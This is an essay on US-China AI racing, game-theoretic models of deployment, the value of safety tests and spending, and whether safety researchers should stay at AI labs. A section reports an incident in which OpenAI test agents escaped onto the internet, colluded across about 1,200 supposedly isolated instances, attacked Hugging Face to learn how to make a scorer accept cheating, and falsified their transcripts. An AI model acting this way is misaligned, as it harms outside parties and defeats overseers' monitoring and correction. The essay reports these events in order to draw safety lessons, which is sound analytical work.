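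A lead is useful for safety as well as for national power. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix software before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a two-month American delay left an independent Chinese developer only four months behind, defenders would have four months to prepare instead of six. If the Chinese developer were copying American models, defenders would still have six months, and the dangerous ability would arrive two months later for everyone.

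### Would China slow down too?

Chinese officials have spoken about the danger more readily than Trump has. At the September summit, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

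China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could make Chinese models safer, and complying with them might take time, but they wouldn't necessarily slow the growth of capabilities.

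The export controls China proposed in October are even weaker evidence of restraint. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that preventing misuse was one of the commerce ministry's stated aims. But the draft would not limit what Chinese companies build at home, and it would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

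Chinese developers talk openly about going faster. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI that matches people but not yet in AI that far surpasses them. If so, they may worry less than their American rivals about losing control of AI.

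In September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls China's statement "light on details".

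A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick call could explain that it was an accident. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which, like a hotline, doesn't require anyone to slow down.

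In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, so a country could honor it while developing AI as fast as possible.

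None of this is verified restraint, because no outsider can check whether China has limited its AI development. But it also doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did, because the United States has not offered to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese official who read that and Trump's posts could likewise conclude that China can't risk slowing down because America won't.

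Each side also suspects the other's motives. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Earlier talks went badly because the two delegations had different expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. It lists open-source models, chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the issues a new dialogue has to settle.

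### Would second place be permanent?

One argument that it would is that AI may soon speed up its own development, so a lead that looks unimportant today could become decisive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country's military research becomes twice as productive every year. A six-month lead would then make its research about 1.4 times as productive as its rival's. If productivity doubled every three months, the same lead would make its research four times as productive, which might be enough to find a defense against the rival's missiles or break into its command systems.

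The claim that the United States couldn't regain a lost lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that its lead is short. If Chinese companies can match the best American models within months, partly by copying them, then American companies could presumably also catch up after falling behind. A lost lead might become impossible to regain if the leader stopped releasing its models, which would leave rivals nothing to copy, or if progress became so fast that a few months were enough to win. Both are possible, but they would also make the present gap a poor guide to who would win.

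History is only mildly reassuring about what would happen if China took the lead. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But AI might help design its successors, which nuclear weapons couldn't do, so a lead in AI could be harder to close.

How much the lead matters also depends on which catastrophe people fear. Who builds the AI is crucial if the danger is an authoritarian government using it to dominate others. But if the danger is that nobody can control the AI, an American system that escapes is as bad as an equally dangerous Chinese one.

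### Rushing when waiting would be better for both

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025) concludes that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however terrible, would not make two rival states wait to deploy artificial general intelligence. Unlike the models of racing described earlier, Tan's focuses on the moment when a state could deploy it and has to decide whether to go first.

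The two states are identical, and whichever deploys first ends the game. More time for safety research improves the odds that the AI is safe. If it is safe, the first state gets nearly all of its value. If it isn't, both states suffer the same harm. The payoffs are

first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)H − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)H

where:

- V is the value of a safe AI.
- π is the probability that the AI is safe.
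- H is the harm that a catastrophe does to each state.
- I is what the first state spends on deployment.
- S is the second state's share of the value, which Tan takes to be about zero.

The expected harm, (1 − π)H, is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a state compares going first with going second. Suppose V = 50, π = 0.8, I = 10 and S = 0:

| Outcome for one state | If the harm is 200 | If the harm is 400 |
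|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −10 | −50 |
| Its rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed. But a state that expects its rival to deploy gains 30 by going first, whether the harm is 200 or 400.

A state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 12.5 here. Deployment is worth the risk to the state only if V is above (I + (1 − π)H)/((1 − S)π), which is 62.5 if the harm H is 200 and 112.5 if it is 400. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range but doesn't discourage anyone from deploying.

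The result depends on assuming that the rival is certain to deploy. There may instead be some chance that if one state waits, its rival waits too and nobody deploys. With a harm of 200, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 75 percent. With a harm of 400, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, so under this assumption a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation similarly becomes stable once the harm outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default.

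That may be a fair description of 2026, but because the model assumes that China wouldn't slow down, it can't be used as evidence that China wouldn't.

Distrust increases the incentive to deploy first. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, and an unsafe AI would cause a harm of 200, then it gains another 20 by going first. This brings its total gain to 50, and it would rather deploy a worthless AI than let its rival deploy one. Under these assumptions, the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan gives Amodei as an example of this thinking. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although his remark about authoritarian states comes close to describing such a strategy.

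### Changing the payoffs

Tan considers two ways to stop the rush. One is to require each state to pay a deposit before it deploys, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal 2H, the combined harm to both states (400 in the example), for them to wait as long as is best for both together. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

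A company might take such a penalty seriously because a court can seize its money. It is much harder to imagine the American or Chinese government entrusting hundreds of billions of dollars to a third party. Tan also admits that a state might accept the loss if it expected to win lasting dominance.

The other way is to share the prize. The necessary share for the second state is

S = (1 − π)H / (I + 2(1 − π)H)

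which is 40/90, or about 44 percent, when the harm is 200. At 50 percent there is no advantage in going first at all. The obvious difficulty is that the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. States could share some benefits earlier, for instance by giving each other access to medical AI.

Current American policy aims to keep China behind through chip controls and measures against copying. If these work, they also reduce what China can expect if it comes second. They may therefore give the United States more time but also give China more reason to hurry. That is not a decisive argument against them, since a rival without enough chips can't deploy first however much it wants to.

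Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because they leave the prize unchanged. OpenAI's two training pauses suggest that an accident can slow a company at least briefly. An accident is much less certain to slow a government that believes it is about to lose.

### If nobody can verify a slowdown

Skeptics argue that even if China agreed to slow down, the United States could never be sure that it had done so. Inspectors can count the buildings in a data center complex, but it is harder to tell whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Satellites cannot detect better algorithms, and a stolen model fits on a few hard drives. Neither government would let the other's inspectors move freely through its military laboratories.

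These objections are strong against any agreement that bans AI research in general, but weaker against limits on the largest training runs, which need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Monitoring built into the chips, which Tan mentions along with independent safety audits, could help. The restrictions on rented computing may make monitoring harder in the long run, because Washington can ask questions about a data center in a friendly country but will learn less about Chinese chips in a data center in China.

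Verification doesn't have to be perfect, since companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep pacing despite slow detection if the danger is high enough. States would probably be less forgiving of slow detection than companies, because they have more to lose.

Good verification could even cause a rush at the end. The leader can take its time while monitoring shows that its rival is far from deployment. But once monitoring shows that the leader is nearly ready, Tan argues, the state behind may deploy something unsafe in desperation. In the example with a harm of 200, the state behind would get −40 by waiting for the leader to deploy and −35 by rushing out an AI with a 70 percent chance of being safe, so it would rush. If the harm were 400, it would get −80 by waiting and −95 by rushing, so it would wait. The size of the harm affects the choice here because the AI that the state would rush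 out is less safe than its rival's.

If verification turns out to be impossible, the United States can still use some of its lead for safety work without China's agreement. If it started six months ahead of an independent rival, it could delay by two months and remain four months ahead. Two more delays of that length would use up the lead, unless it found a way to rebuild it.

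## Is risk analysis worth continuing whatever rivals do?

A developer that is a few months ahead can use some of its lead to be cautious, but it has to know when caution is worth the time. Risk analysis can help it judge when going fast is safe, which is one reason to continue the analysis during a race. Defenders of the work give three more reasons: a catastrophe would hurt the winner too, preparation takes years and so has to start before a crisis, and one developer's safety findings can protect other developers.

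None of these arguments needs rivals to cooperate. But analysis helps with a launch decision only if some result could change it.

### When a test can change the decision

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new system is unsafe. Launching gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, so the average result of launching is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The company has a test that flags 80 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones.

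The system passes the test 83 percent of the time. If it passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4 percent, and launching is worth about 7.3 on average. If the test flags the system, the chance rises to 0.08/0.17, or 47 percent, and launching is worth about −42.

Let W be the value of waiting. W is high for a company with no close rivals, which can improve the system and launch later, and low or negative for a company about to lose its customers to a competitor. A company that launches if the system passes the test and waits if the test flags it gets 6.1 + 0.17W on average. Without the test, the company can either wait and get W or launch and get −1 on average, so it takes whichever is higher.

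| Value of waiting (W) | Best choice without the test | Value without the test | Value with the test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wait | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | Wait | 6 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Wait | 1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| −1 | Either | −1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| −40 | Launch | −1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| −45 | Launch | −1 | −1 | 0 |

When waiting is worth 6, the test adds only 1.1 because the company can do fairly well without launching. If competition cuts the value of waiting to 1, the test adds 5.3, because a pass lets the company launch a system that is probably safe instead of waiting for little gain. Once the value of waiting falls below about −42, the test adds nothing, because the company would launch even a flagged system. Competition therefore makes analysis more valuable up to a point, but makes it worthless if the pressure is so strong that no result could change the decision.

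These figures leave out what the company loses by running the test. If that loss were 2, the test would be worthwhile when waiting is worth 1, but not when waiting is worth 6. The company may also undervalue the test because of the hazard externality. If it counted only a fifth of the harm from an unsafe launch, it would value the test at 0.9 instead of 5.3 when waiting is worth 1.

The test's value also depends on how many unsafe systems it catches. If it catches only 40 percent because models recognize tests and behave better during them, its value falls from 5.3 to 1.2. Research on the tests themselves may therefore be among the most useful.

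### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, a group of agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an attack that led OpenAI to pause training. Most of the activity came from a research model the company had never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

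OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

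OpenAI then let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three, listed five things she had got wrong beforehand. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and 700 of them joined the attack. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately. Some agents gave up on their own tasks to gather information for the others.

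Cotra had also assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their hacking problems, but they already had a way to produce the answers by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept the cheating as legitimate.

That difference affects how a company should prevent another attack. A company that blamed stolen answers would restrict access to the answer key, but that wouldn't have stopped agents that didn't need it. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to defeat.

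The agents had also tried to falsify their records. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, more than 7 percent of transcripts contained deliberately false entries. The false entries the investigators saw were small, obvious trials, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a company that relies on such records to catch misbehavior needs to know that its agents have started experimenting with falsifying them.

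OpenAI's analysis identified conditions that made the behavior more likely. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed with each other. The agents were also allowed far more reasoning than customers' agents are, and they rarely gave up. In later trials, the model attacked computer infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

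The outside investigation covered only one week, although the unauthorized messaging began in May and the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after that week. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they did not assess its safeguards or check its account of events. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent inquiry.

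Cotra goes further than the findings and thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The transcripts can't show how near a takeover is, but under either explanation a company should want to know when its agents start cooperating without permission.

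### Preparation and shared findings

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company can turn on a monitor quickly, but only if researchers have already built it and learned what to look for.

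Companies also need to decide in advance who can stop an experiment. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour is far too short to write such a rule or train someone to read the transcripts. More money would help a company hire people during a crisis, but the new staff wouldn't have months of experience.

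Other developers can learn from the incident without having one of their own. They can check whether their agents behave worse on impossible tasks, and they can reward agents for stopping safely. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

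Sharing safety findings can benefit a developer even if it helps a rival. In Tan's example of two states rushing to deploy AI, a safe system is worth 50 to the state that deploys it first, and each state loses 200 in a catastrophe. Making the system one percentage point more likely to be safe is worth 0.01 × (50 + 200) = 2.5 to the state that deploys it and 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the state that loses the race. So even a state rushing to win has good reason to want its rival's system to be safe.

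This argument is weaker for dangers that a winner could direct at someone else, such as AI-designed weapons. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also warns that people who value their own survival may still accept large gambles, so sharing safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, suppose a government would refuse to launch a system with a 15 percent chance of disaster but would accept 9 percent. If a borrowed technique cut the risk from 15 to 9 percent, the government would launch a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, creating a 9 percent chance of disaster.

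### How much would safety be worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. His main calculation ignores future generations. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or roughly 5 percent of GDP a year if spread over two decades.

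In the full model, society spends a share s of its income every year for T years, after which it faces a single risk of extinction. Spending more lowers the risk, but with diminishing returns. The best share satisfies

e^(as) = a × φ × δ₀ × V × (1 − s)²

where:

- δ₀ is the risk without any spending, 1 percent in the baseline.
- φ is the fraction of the risk that spending could ever remove, 0.5 in the baseline.
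- a is the effectiveness of spending, equal to −T ln(1 − ξ). Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, a is 6.93.
- V is the value of the life that people would have left after T years, in years of consumption. It is about 122, after discounting.
- (1 − s)² reflects the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

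The right-hand side is 4.23 × (1 − s)², which equals the left-hand side at s = 0.158. Jones therefore finds that the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

These results, from the March 2025 version, look far too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, while reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.4 years. The cost is almost four times the benefit. The formula appears to count ten years of lower consumption as one. Dividing the right-hand side by T would correct this.

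| Assumptions | Best share by Jones's formula | Best share after dividing by T |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Starting risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |

With the correction and the other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent or more, so many of them think it is. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. The arithmetic supports this only if one thinks the risk is at least a few percent or gives future generations some weight.

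Smaller budgets are easier to defend, because the model uses a pessimistic estimate of what the first dollars achieve. In the model, spending 1 percent of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion in the United States, would eliminate only 0.7 percent of the removable risk. That sum is more than a thousand times the earlier rough estimate of the AI safety field's annual cost. If the first $300 billion eliminated more than about 1.6 percent of the removable risk, some spending would pay for itself even in the baseline. That seems likely because so little has been spent so far, but nobody has measured it.

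### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past events, on a well-tested theory or on their own judgment. AI has never caused an extinction, no tested theory predicts one, and nobody has a track record of judging such events correctly. They concluded that governments shouldn't base burdensome restrictions on survey estimates of the risk.

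After the correction, the best budget in Jones's model is zero if the starting risk is 1 percent and 8.3 percent of GDP if it is 5 percent. No available evidence can firmly distinguish between those two levels of risk.

Deciding whether to investigate requires much less precision. In the testing example, if waiting is worth 1, the test adds value whenever the starting probability is between about 1.1 and 28.6 percent. Two people who put the danger at 2 percent and 25 percent should therefore both run it. Investigators can also learn useful things without estimating a probability, as they did when they found agents tampering with records.

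Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose studying the risks. Both contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. Research can ease this dilemma by producing evidence sooner.

Their objection still rules out some common arguments. A median survey answer can't justify a particular budget or length of pause. A person who puts the danger at one in a thousand would gain nothing from the test in the example, however worried researchers are.

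### Does caution cost lives?

Bostrom, whose earlier work argued for putting existential risk first, now gives the best-known argument against long delays. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure disease and aging. If a safe one raised the average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy even at a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

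That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research makes the system less dangerous over time, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where:

- p₀ is the risk of killing everyone if the launch happens now.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 20 percent a year, r = −ln 0.8 = 0.223.
- m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 a year.
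- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year.

If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table applies it to four cases.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 31.8% |

Most people would find a 10 percent chance of killing everyone appalling, but if the assumptions are right, waiting longer would mean fewer expected years of life. That result depends mostly on the prospect of longer lives. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) reports that fairly risk-averse people should accept a risk of at most 2 percent in exchange for faster economic growth, but about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates.

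In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks such a gamble should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Counting future generations changes the answer. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths at the present death rate. Bostrom earlier calculated that lowering existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, which would justify the delay. He acknowledges that his new paper covers only people now alive and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

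His argument is also much stronger against long pauses than against analysis. In one version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which does better than any delay fixed in advance. He expects safety research to be most productive just after a system becomes capable enough to launch, because researchers can study the system itself. A short pause then would help more than one years earlier.

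People who call for delay still have to say what they would do with the time. If a safe system could prevent most deaths, a month of unnecessary delay would result in up to 5 million preventable deaths.

### Would resilience be a better investment?

Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, favor resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its cause. Vaccine factories help against natural pandemics as well as engineered ones, and secure software helps against human hackers as well as AI. These measures would be useful even if fears about AI prove wrong, while a study of deceptive models might not be.

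The testing example shows when this objection is strongest. Suppose resilience halves the loss from an unsafe launch, from 100 to 50. If waiting is worth 1, resilience alone adds 3 and the test alone adds 5.3. Together they add 6.3, less than the sum, because each reduces the benefit of the other. If waiting is worth −40, the test alone adds only 0.3, while resilience alone adds 5. Resilience is therefore the better investment when competition is so fierce that developers would ignore a warning.

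The Hugging Face attack offers some support for continuing risk analysis whatever rivals do. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so outside defenses worked sooner than the developer's own monitoring. But Hugging Face couldn't discover from its own systems why the agents had attacked. Finding out required OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning, and without them OpenAI wouldn't have known what to fix.

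Resilience work also needs risk analysis to guide it. Defenders have limited money, and tests of what new models can do help them decide whether to secure hospitals' software or stockpile protective equipment first. General preparations may not be enough for loss of control, because it is hard to say what would halve the damage from a system that could get around defenders' countermeasures.

The objection is strong for misuse, though. A funder could reasonably choose to fund better outbreak detection over another study of whether models can help make pathogens.

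### Does safety work inside companies help them race?

In his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked safety researchers at the leading developers to consider whether they should stay. He wrote that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", partly because this work can conflict with shipping the next model. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

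Critics of the companies are harsher, arguing that safety teams make racing look responsible. A respected team reassures customers, recruits and legislators, and the company can use their trust to develop AI faster. The MisAnthropic Statement makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's "safety branding".

Some insiders share part of this view. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He was leaving Anthropic to continue risk analysis at METR.

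Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. The Hugging Face investigation depended on both. Outsiders interpreted the transcripts, but OpenAI staff supplied them, and only the company could rerun its unreleased model to see which safeguards would have helped. If every safety researcher left, companies would probably keep building their models with fewer people watching.

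Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to it. That money makes it more practical than before for researchers to leave AI developers, since they can continue their work without helping one compete. LawZero still can't inspect a company's unreleased models without the company's permission.

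An inside team does more than improve its employer's image only if its findings change what the company does. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. One team noticed warning signs in May, but the July attack still happened. OpenAI then put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Researchers deciding whether to stay could ask their company to state, before a test begins, which results would stop a launch. If the company refuses, or launches despite such a result, Bengio's case for leaving is hard to rebut.
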